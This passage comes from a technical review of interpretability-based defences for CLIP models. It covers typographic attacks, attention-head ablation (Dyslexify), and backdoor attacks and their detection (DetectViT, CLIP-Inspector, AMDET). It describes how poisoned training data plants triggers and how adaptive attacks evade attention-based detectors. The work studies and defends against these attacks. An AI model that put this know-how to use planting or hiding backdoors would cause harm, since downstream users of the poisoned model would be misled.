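To rank the heads, the team added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. The Typographic Attention Score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the share of its attention to image patches that falls on the text, summed over the photographs $x$:

$$T^{l,h} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}$$

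Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to token $i$, and token 0 is the class token itself. In ViT-B-16, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe started to improve rapidly just after the first of these heads.

The text was always in the same place, so a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score highly. The evidence is better for the top head in ViT-B-16, head 5 of layer 6. It attends more to the image patches when a picture contains added text, and more to the class token otherwise. Its total attention to the patches distinguished images with added text from the originals with an AUC of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The head also attended to the patches in some ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the team found watermarks and copyright tags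 in them.

### Selecting a set of heads

Dyslexify uses the ranking to build a set of heads to ablate:

1. Take the next head in the ranking and ablate it together with the heads already in the set.
2. If accuracy on images with added words doesn't improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
3. If accuracy on ordinary images is at least one percentage point below that of the intact model, stop without adding the head.
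4. Otherwise, add the head to the set and return to step 1.

The ablation sets a head's output to zero at the class token only. The head still writes to the patch tokens, so later heads can read word information from those tokens. Everything after the ablated head runs again, so the result is a total effect.

In a separate experiment, the team varied the share of the selected heads' attention that went to the class token instead of the patches. As this share rose from 0 to 1, CLIP assigned less probability to the written word and more to the object. This is good evidence that these heads carry the word information that causes the mistakes.

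### Accuracy gained and lost

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without added words. It also includes a simple alternative that Hufe and colleagues tested, in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them before CLIP receives the image.

| Model | Heads ablated | Words added, intact model | Words added, Dyslexify | Words added, blurred | Ordinary images, intact model | Ordinary images, Dyslexify |
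|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H-14 | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-g-14 | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Dyslexify gained 17 to 22 points on images with words and lost less than one point on ordinary images. It also gained 9 to 31 points on three test sets that include photographs of objects with words on sticky notes. Blurring worked better in every model, with almost no loss on ordinary images, but it requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once. The comparison used only printed words, which may be easier to detect than handwriting.

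The paper lists 288 heads for ViT-L-14 and 384 for ViT-H-14, which would mean 12 heads per layer, but both models have 16. This may be only an error in the table. If the search used the same count, it left out a quarter of the heads in these models.

Ablating these heads also makes CLIP worse at tasks that require reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, accuracy fell by 30 points in ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14, and by 12 to 20 points in the larger models. ViT-H-14 still recognised 51% of the words, so the ablation doesn't remove all reading ability. The method therefore suits applications where text is a distraction. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, added words lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

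### Sparse features for each head

A head's attention to text doesn't show what information the head takes from it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, try to measure this by splitting each head's output into sparse features, which are directions in the output. Only a few are active for any one image, so each is more likely to have a recognisable meaning.

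Each layer in the last 20% of the network has its own transcoder, a small network trained on ImageNet images without the labels. The transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so each feature belongs to exactly one head. A joint decoder predicts the output of the whole attention layer.

They then score the features in two ways. One is the Clarity Score, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most. The score is high for a mallard feature, because its images look alike, and low for a text feature, whose images may be a product label, a book cover and an engraved plaque.

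The normalised Text Attribution Score uses images with text added at a known place. Let $g_i$ be how well the head's value vector for token $i$ matches the feature, $\alpha_i$ the attention to that token, and $s_i$ the attention score before the softmax. The feature's activation $b$ and its gradient are:

$$b = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i \,(g_i - b)$$

More attention to a token strengthens the feature only if that token matches the feature better than the weighted average does. The method sets negative gradients to zero and averages the rest over the text patches to get $A_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches to get $A_{\text{other}}$. The score is $A_{\text{text}} / (A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{other}})$.

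The Text Attribution Score can differ from Dyslexify's score. Suppose a head pays 0.6 of its attention to a text patch with $g = 1$ and 0.4 to an object patch with $g = 3$. Then $b$ is 1.8, and the gradients are −0.48 for the text and +0.48 for the object. Dyslexify's score for this image is 0.6, but the Text Attribution Score is 0 because the feature depends on the object.

### Selecting lexical heads and redirecting their attention

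A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The method classifies a head as lexical if its Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer, or if its Text Attribution Score is far enough above the average. The Clarity Score requires no class labels or added text. The threshold for the Text Attribution Score comes from a small set of images with added words.

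In the lexical heads, the method redirects all of the class token's attention to itself, so these heads no longer pass it information from the image patches. A gated version does this only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. Choosing the gate's threshold requires labelled images with added words.

The table gives average accuracy over the same five model sizes. Disentangling and PAINT are small datasets of images of objects with sticky notes, and "Edited ImageNet" has signs, billboards and other text added by an image generator. The Defense-Prefix method learns a token to put before the class name in the caption.

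| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact models | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
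| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The new method did better on most of the tests, but Dyslexify's original figures are slightly higher on PAINT. The new method's large lead on Disentangling is hard to interpret because the two studies can't have run that test in the same way. The intact models averaged 45.6% in the new study and 51.2% in Dyslexify's own evaluation.

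The advantage also comes mainly from the three largest models. In ViT-L-14, the Dyslexify rerun scored 69.3% on RTA-100, compared with 66.2% for the Clarity Score and 67.7% for the Text Attribution Score. In ViT-bigG-14, selecting heads by Clarity Score lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.3 points, well above the limit of about one point in the paper's abstract. Gating reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

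Liu and colleagues also compared their selected heads with 20 random sets of the same size from the same late layers, a control that Dyslexify lacks. On Edited ImageNet, the heads chosen by Clarity Score beat the best random set in every model, though in ViT-bigG-14 the lead was only 0.2 points. The average random set lowered accuracy on that dataset in three of the five models, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points.

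### How much the sparse features add

The sparse features matter less for the Text Attribution Score than for the Clarity Score. The label-free paper also ranked heads by how much of their gradient fell on the text, without any learned features. This ranking predicted the effects of ablating single heads slightly better than the Text Attribution Score did.

Another method from the same group, published in July, replaces the learned features with random directions in each head's output. Its accuracy averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 74.7% on PAINT, slightly higher than with learned features, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.5 points. In ViT-H-14, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3% by changing 15 heads. Changing only the four highest-scoring heads raised it to 66.5%.

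The Clarity Score, however, needs features specific to individual heads. When the label-free study used features learned from all the heads together, the score's correlation with the effects of ablating single heads fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B-16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H-14.

The word "lexical" may also overstate what the scores measure. Scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B-16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H-14 (0.79). The method therefore detects heads that respond to writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B-16, even replacing the text with a plain border gave a useful ranking, so some of its "lexical" heads may simply respond to borders.

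The intervention helped much less in generative vision-language models, which usually take in all the patch tokens instead of one class token. Disabling the lexical heads raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and had almost no effect in InternVL3.5. In Gemma-3 12B, disabling random heads worked equally well on two of the three difficulty levels.

### Are these the letter heads?

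In ViT-L-14, Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan to identify head 8 of layer 22 as the letter head. Neither Dyslexify nor the label-free paper tests whether its method selects heads with this label.

The examples in the label-free paper suggest the overlap may be incomplete. Its two sample text features for ViT-L-14 both belong to head 13 of layer 23. TextSpan's descriptions of that head include "Photo taken in a museum" and "Collage of vintage magazine clippings", but none of them mentions letters.

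Both results could be right. TextSpan ranks descriptions by how much of a head's variation they explain on ImageNet, where most pictures contain little text. A head that passes on written words may also add their meaning, rather than their letters, to the image representation. If it moves the representation toward "goose" whenever that word appears in an image, TextSpan might describe it as an animal head.

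A more direct test would be to compare each head's margin share for "goose" over "cat" on the same cat photograph with and without the word "Goose". If the selected heads account for most of the change, they affect the prediction directly. If their shares hardly change but ablating them still corrects the prediction, they must act through later components. None of these papers reports this comparison.

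Head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B-16 probably acts through later components, since direct effects are small that early. An analysis of the last four layers would miss this head, and the label-free method misses it because it searches only the last 20% of the layers. Yet on RTA-100 the label-free method reached 66.1% or 68.7% in this model, depending on the score used, compared with 67.9% for the Dyslexify rerun. Blocking late heads therefore seems enough to prevent many of the mistakes, even if some of the word information enters the class token earlier.

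## Finding heads altered by a backdoor attack

Typographic attacks exploit something CLIP learned from ordinary captions, whereas a backdoor is a response that an attacker has planted in the model. A backdoored model behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. It then predicts the attacker's target class regardless of what else the image shows. If the target is "boat", the model might classify a photograph of a duck correctly but classify it as a boat once the trigger is added.

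The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Researchers report it together with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. An effective backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so ordinary benchmarks don't reveal it. The success rate needs a baseline because even a clean model assigns some images to the target class. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reports a rate of about 10% for clean CLIP encoders on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

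Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data can give a backdoor attack an almost perfect success rate. Most people who use CLIP download a model that somebody else trained, so they can't check the data.

### Triggered images, infected heads and compromised models

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them may be no help with the others.

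| Object of the test | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered image | Does this image contain a trigger? | Whether anyone has altered the image encoder |
| Infected head | Does this head's contribution change abnormally when the trigger is present? | Whether other components also carry the backdoor |
| Compromised model | Does this model have a backdoor? | Which components carry it |

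An infected head is detectable only on triggered images, because the model has to behave normally on clean ones and its heads may look normal there too. Someone who has just received a suspicious model and has never seen the trigger therefore can't start by looking for infected heads. The search is possible when checking images as they arrive, since one of them may contain the trigger.

### Which components the trigger affects

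He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, split the representations of triggered images into terms for patches, heads and MLPs to see which the attacks had affected. A trigger confined to a small patch mainly affects attention heads, while a perturbation spread over the whole image mainly affects MLPs. The infected heads are concentrated in the last layer, and the infected MLPs are spread over several late layers.

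The difference between the triggers is consistent with how attention heads and MLPs work. A small trigger occupies only a few patches, and a head can carry its information to the class token by attending to those patches. A faint image-wide pattern is present in every patch, so heads can pick it up without changing where they attend. Heads must still bring the pattern's information to the class token, because MLPs can't move information between tokens, but that information may not stand out until a late MLP has processed it.

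The label "infected" describes a head's output. A last-layer head receives patch tokens that all the earlier layers have processed. If an attack changed what those layers write to the tokens, the head could pass the change on and look infected even with its original weights. The decomposition shows which term makes an abnormal contribution to the final sum, but not where the attack changed the network.

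He et al. found that some heads in the last layer are not infected and keep their original roles, such as colour or location. An auditor running TextSpan on a backdoored model could therefore still find the usual colour and location heads, so finding them is no evidence that the model is clean.

The concentration in the last layer may also depend on how one measures infection. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared TextSpan's descriptions in clean and backdoored versions of ViT-L-14, and found heads in layers 20, 22 and 23 (the last layer) whose apparent concept changed when the trigger was present. A new description means the head's output varies along different directions, which can happen without a large effect on the prediction.

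### Comparing a head with its clean reference

He and colleagues propose defences that work while the model is in use. These defences detect the infected heads for an incoming image, then either repair those heads' representations or reject the image if too many heads are infected. The researchers report that the defences were effective in their experiments.

An invented example shows one simple way to do this. For each head, run a set of clean images through the suspect model, and record the head's average contribution $\bar{c}$ and its typical distance from that average, $\sigma$. For a new image with contribution $c$, calculate:

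$$d = \frac{\| c - \bar{c} \|}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \| c_k - \bar{c} \|^2}$$

where $c_k$ is the head's contribution for clean image $k$ and $K$ is the number of clean images. A head with $d$ above 3 counts as infected.

Suppose three heads, P, Q and R, make up the whole image representation. The new image shows a duck with a trigger, and the attacker's target is "boat". As in the earlier examples, the class embeddings are (1, 0) for "boat", (0.8, 0.6) for "waterbird" and (0.6, 0.8) for "landbird".

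| Head | Clean average | Typical distance | Contribution on the new image | Distance from average | $d$ | Margin share, boat over waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 3) | 0.5 | (6, 0) | 5.0 | 10.0 | +1.20 |
| Q | (3, 2) | 1.0 | (3.6, 2.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.96 |
| R | (1, 1) | 2.0 | (4, 1) | 3.0 | 1.5 | +0.20 |

The shares add up to +0.44, so the model predicts "boat". Only head P is infected. Head R moved three times as far as head Q, but R varies a lot between clean images, so its $d$ is still small.

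To repair P, we replace its contribution with its clean average, (2, 3). Its margin share falls from +1.20 to −1.40 and the total becomes −2.16, so the model now predicts "waterbird". The calculation never used the trigger or the target class. "Boat" appears in the table only to show the effect on the prediction.

The repair also removes any information P provided about the duck. This matters little if only a few heads need repair, but if a trigger infected most of the last layer, the model would have less information for classifying the image, and rejecting it would be safer.

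Replacing a head's term in the final sum captures only that head's direct effect. This limitation matters less for heads in the last layer, because only that layer's MLP comes after them.

### How much clean data the comparison needs

We can estimate an average from as few as 100 clean images, and the estimate will typically be off by a tenth of $\sigma$. We need more images to estimate a threshold such as the value of $d$ that only 1% of clean images exceed, because we would expect only one image in 100 to lie above it.

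A single distance can also miss an infected head whose output shifts only slightly, but in a direction that never varies on clean images. Dividing the shift in each direction by the normal variation in that direction could catch this. A head in ViT-L-14 writes in up to 64 directions, so estimating the variation in all of them requires more than 64 clean images, and several times that for stable estimates.

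The reference images must also resemble those the model will receive. For example, the colour head in ViT-L behaves differently on photographs and drawings, so a reference made only from photographs might flag it on a harmless drawing. If some of the supposedly clean images contain the trigger, they inflate $\sigma$ and make the infected head look normal.

Testing many heads at once produces false alarms. Suppose that each of the 16 heads in the last layer of ViT-L-14 exceeds its threshold on 1% of clean images, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, while the chance that three or more do is only about 1 in 2,000. This is a good reason to reject images only when several heads are infected. In practice, heads often respond to the same things, so they would exceed their thresholds together more often than independent heads would.

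A trusted clean copy of the model would give a better reference, since one could run both copies on the same image and compare them head by head. But anyone with such a copy could usually use it instead of the suspect model. The comparison is more useful when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one.

### Triggers that act through MLPs

If an image-wide trigger acts mainly through MLPs, every head in the table above could have a $d$ near 1 while an MLP term pushes the model toward "boat". A defence that examines only heads would fail to flag this image, and repairing heads wouldn't correct the prediction.

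The same comparison works for MLP terms, because they are also vectors in the final sum. A quicker test is to replace all the MLP terms with their averages, which does little harm to clean OpenCLIP models. In a backdoored model, this would show how much of the attack depends on the MLPs' direct effects, and might disable the attack with little harm to the model. It would not affect a backdoor in which the MLPs change the patch tokens and later heads carry the result to the class token.

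### Comparing attention across heads

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggered images by comparing where the heads attend. On a clean image, different heads attend to different regions, and their attention is about equally concentrated. A conspicuous patch trigger makes nearly all the heads attend to the same place. A faint image-wide trigger makes some heads spread their attention widely and others focus on a few patches.

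DetectViT measures these two changes separately. For each head, it takes the class token's attention to the image patches and rescales it to add up to 1. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of every pair of heads in a layer. The entropy variance score uses the entropy of each head's attention:

$$\mathcal{H}^{l,h} = - \sum_{i} \tilde{\alpha}_i^{l,h} \log \tilde{\alpha}_i^{l,h}$$

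Here $\tilde{\alpha}_i^{l,h}$ is the rescaled attention to patch $i$. Entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one patch, and highest if the head attends to all patches equally. The score is the variance of this entropy across the heads of a layer. For both scores, DetectViT uses the layer with the highest value.

A made-up layer with two heads and four patches shows how each score responds.

| Image | Attention of head 1 | Attention of head 2 | Consistency | Entropy variance |
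|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.31 | 0 |
| Trigger in the fourth patch | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Image-wide trigger | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The method flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean images. Between 64 and 128 clean images are enough because there are only two scores to calibrate. These images needn't come from the dataset the model will be used on.

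One test used BadCLIP, which attacks a ViT-B-32 CLIP model with a patch trigger. DetectViT flagged all 2,500 triggered ImageNet pictures and 0.17% of the 47,500 clean ones. Another test used BadVision, which attacks the CLIP encoder of the generative model LLaVA-1.5 with an image-wide trigger. DetectViT flagged 96% of 100 triggered images and 3% of 1,900 clean ones. The consistency score alone detected none of the BadVision images, so all the detections came from the entropy variance. Both scores tended to peak in the deeper layers, which fits the finding that infected components are in the later layers.

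The 0.17% false-alarm rate comes from calibrating with 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Calibrating with the same number of images from six other datasets gave higher rates on the BadCLIP model, between 2.65% and 8.52%. Detection stayed at 100%, but false alarms matter a lot when triggers are rare. If one image in 1,000 contains a trigger, a 3% false-alarm rate means about 30 false alarms for every real detection.

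Attention patterns seem to reveal some image-wide triggers that an analysis of head contributions might miss. In a further test on ViT-B-32, DetectViT flagged 99.1% of images with an optimised image-wide trigger and wrongly flagged 0.64% of clean images. This is consistent with the finding that such triggers mainly affect MLPs, because a head's attention can change without much direct effect on the class score.

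DetectViT identifies triggered images, but not infected heads or compromised encoders. Its consistency score averages over all pairs of heads in a layer, so it doesn't show which heads matter. In one test, the attack altered only the final classifier of a DeiT model. DetectViT still flagged 90.8% of the triggered images, because the trigger attracted attention even in the unaltered encoder. Other eye-catching patterns might therefore cause false alarms. Several of CLIP's heads also attend to printed words, so pictures with large captions would be a useful test.

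An attacker who knows about the method can try to avoid it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier defences that looked for outliers in attention maps. These defences worked well only against patch triggers, and later attacks avoided this kind of detection. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore tested attacks trained to keep their scores normal.

| Attack | Scores the attacker kept down | Triggered images flagged | Attack success rate |
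|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.32% | 14.93% |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% |

The BadVision results don't fully support the team's conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signals without destroying the attack. An attack that succeeds on 35% of triggered images and is never flagged could still be useful to someone who can try several images.

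The method also requires a class token, so it would need changes for models such as Clipstral.

### Detection from the whole image vector

Other methods use only the final image vector, not the individual heads. Huang, Erfani and colleagues use it to find poisoned images in the training data. They found that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods, meaning their nearest neighbours in the shared space are farther away than those of clean images. One likely reason is that poisoned images are rare and differ from everything else, so a random sample of the data contains few others like them.

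A defender can then remove the most suspicious images and retrain the model. The team tried removing 10% of the data, which is a wide safety margin. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, at least 999 of every 1,000 removed images are clean. The method was weaker against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels, and it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

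The search also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images. A repeated pattern in web data can therefore have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

Whole-vector methods can also check images while the model is in use. Huang, Li and colleagues compared DetectViT with two of them. On the BadCLIP model, the better one flagged 93.2% of triggered images but also 16.9% of clean ones. On BadVision, it and DetectViT both caught 96% of triggered images, but it flagged 16.0% of clean images and DetectViT flagged 3%. In this comparison, looking inside the encoder mainly reduced false alarms.

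Checking the whole image vector requires less access than checking individual heads. Many users get image vectors from a service and never see attention weights or head outputs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence for this situation covers parts of an image and measures how far the vector shifts. If covering one small region shifts the vector unusually far, that region may contain a trigger. In one setting, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.46% to 4.87%.

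### Which encoder carries the backdoor

The analysis of image heads assumes that the backdoor is in the image encoder. Xiang and colleagues tested this by combining clean and poisoned encoders of ViT-B-32 models. For three attacks, including the BadCLIP attack above, the success rate was at least 99.9% with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder. With a clean image encoder and a poisoned text encoder, it was about 10%, the same as for a clean model. For these attacks, the image encoder is therefore the right place to look for infected heads.

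Where an attack enters the training data isn't enough to tell which encoder holds the backdoor. For example, an attack that poisoned captions left no reliable backdoor in either encoder, and its success rate was around 0.1% in every combination of image and text encoders.

A different attack, also called BadCLIP, targets prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a task without changing either encoder. Instead of using a fixed template such as "a photo of a dog", a small added network produces the context around each class name. In the version attacked, this context depends on the image. When Xiang and colleagues combined the poisoned prompt mechanism with the trigger, the attack succeeded every time, compared with about 10% of the time when they used only one of the two.

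### Backdoors in learned prompts

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a backdoor is hard to find in the image encoder. The trigger changes the image vector only slightly, but the small network turns this change into a large shift in the class embeddings. The vectors of triggered and clean images largely overlap, so the heads' contributions should also look nearly normal. They must still change at least slightly, since the small network detects the trigger from the image encoder's output.

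The heads' margin shares, however, can change a lot. Suppose a head contributes (2, 3), as P did on an average clean image. With the ordinary embeddings, its margin share for "boat" over "waterbird" is −1.4. If the poisoned prompt moves the embedding of "boat" from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the share becomes +0.2, although the head's contribution is the same. Someone looking for infected heads should therefore compare contributions, not margin shares. If many shares change while the contributions stay the same, the problem is in the text embeddings.

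CLIP-Inspector tests the whole model instead. For each class, it searches for a faint image-wide change that makes the model classify unrelated images as that class. If this is much easier for one class than for the others, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that class. The search needs the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, but no images containing the trigger.

CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 prompt-tuned models. Since 40 of the 50 had backdoors, labeling every model "backdoored" would have been right for 40. The AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the proportion of backdoored models. It was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods, where 0.5 is chance. CLIP-Inspector falsely flagged one of the ten clean models and missed two backdoors. All three errors were on datasets with classes that are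 hard to tell apart.

The reconstructed pattern can also help remove the backdoor. Jindal and colleagues added it to labelled clean images and briefly trained the model to classify them correctly. Averaged over five attacks, the attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, while accuracy on clean images went from 80.6% to 80.8%. Unlike detection, this repair requires labelled images.

CLIP-Inspector also correctly identified backdoors in the image encoder in a small test with three trigger patterns. It can therefore detect a compromised model without assuming which part carries the backdoor, and an analysis of heads could follow.

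### Backdoors in the text encoder

An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies text encoders that give any caption containing a trigger word nearly the same vector, such as the vector for "cat". This threatens image search, where users write the queries. In zero-shot classification, the trigger would have to be in the template or a class name. The image encoder's heads would make the same contributions as before, so examining them would not reveal the attack.

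The team found that the trigger changes the text encoder's attention. Most attention normally goes to the token that marks the beginning of the caption, but in a triggered caption it shifts to the trigger, and the vectors of all the tokens become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their method, AMDET, searches for an input vector that, when inserted into ordinary captions, makes the token vectors similar in this way. It needs the model's weights, about 4,000 captions and a related model that the defender assumes is clean.

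AMDET achieved an average F1 score of 89.9% in tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned models, based on CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP. The F1 score combines the share of backdoored models found with the share of alarms that were correct. False alarms were fairly common for CLIP itself. In one of the two attack settings, AMDET found 275 of 300 backdoored CLIP models, but its precision of 87.3% implies about 40 false alarms on clean ones.

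Backdoors are hard to detect partly because clean models can have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found an input vector that makes OpenAI's official CLIP largely ignore the rest of the caption, even though nobody had planted a backdoor in the model. AMDET tries to filter out such cases by checking how the search objective changes around the vector it finds. The objective usually forms a smooth basin around planted backdoors but is irregular around natural ones.

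AMDET works with the text encoder's output vectors, so it doesn't identify which text heads are responsible. The additive split could help find them, because the text encoder is also a transformer with a residual stream. One could compare each text head's contribution to a class embedding with and without the suspected trigger, as for image heads.
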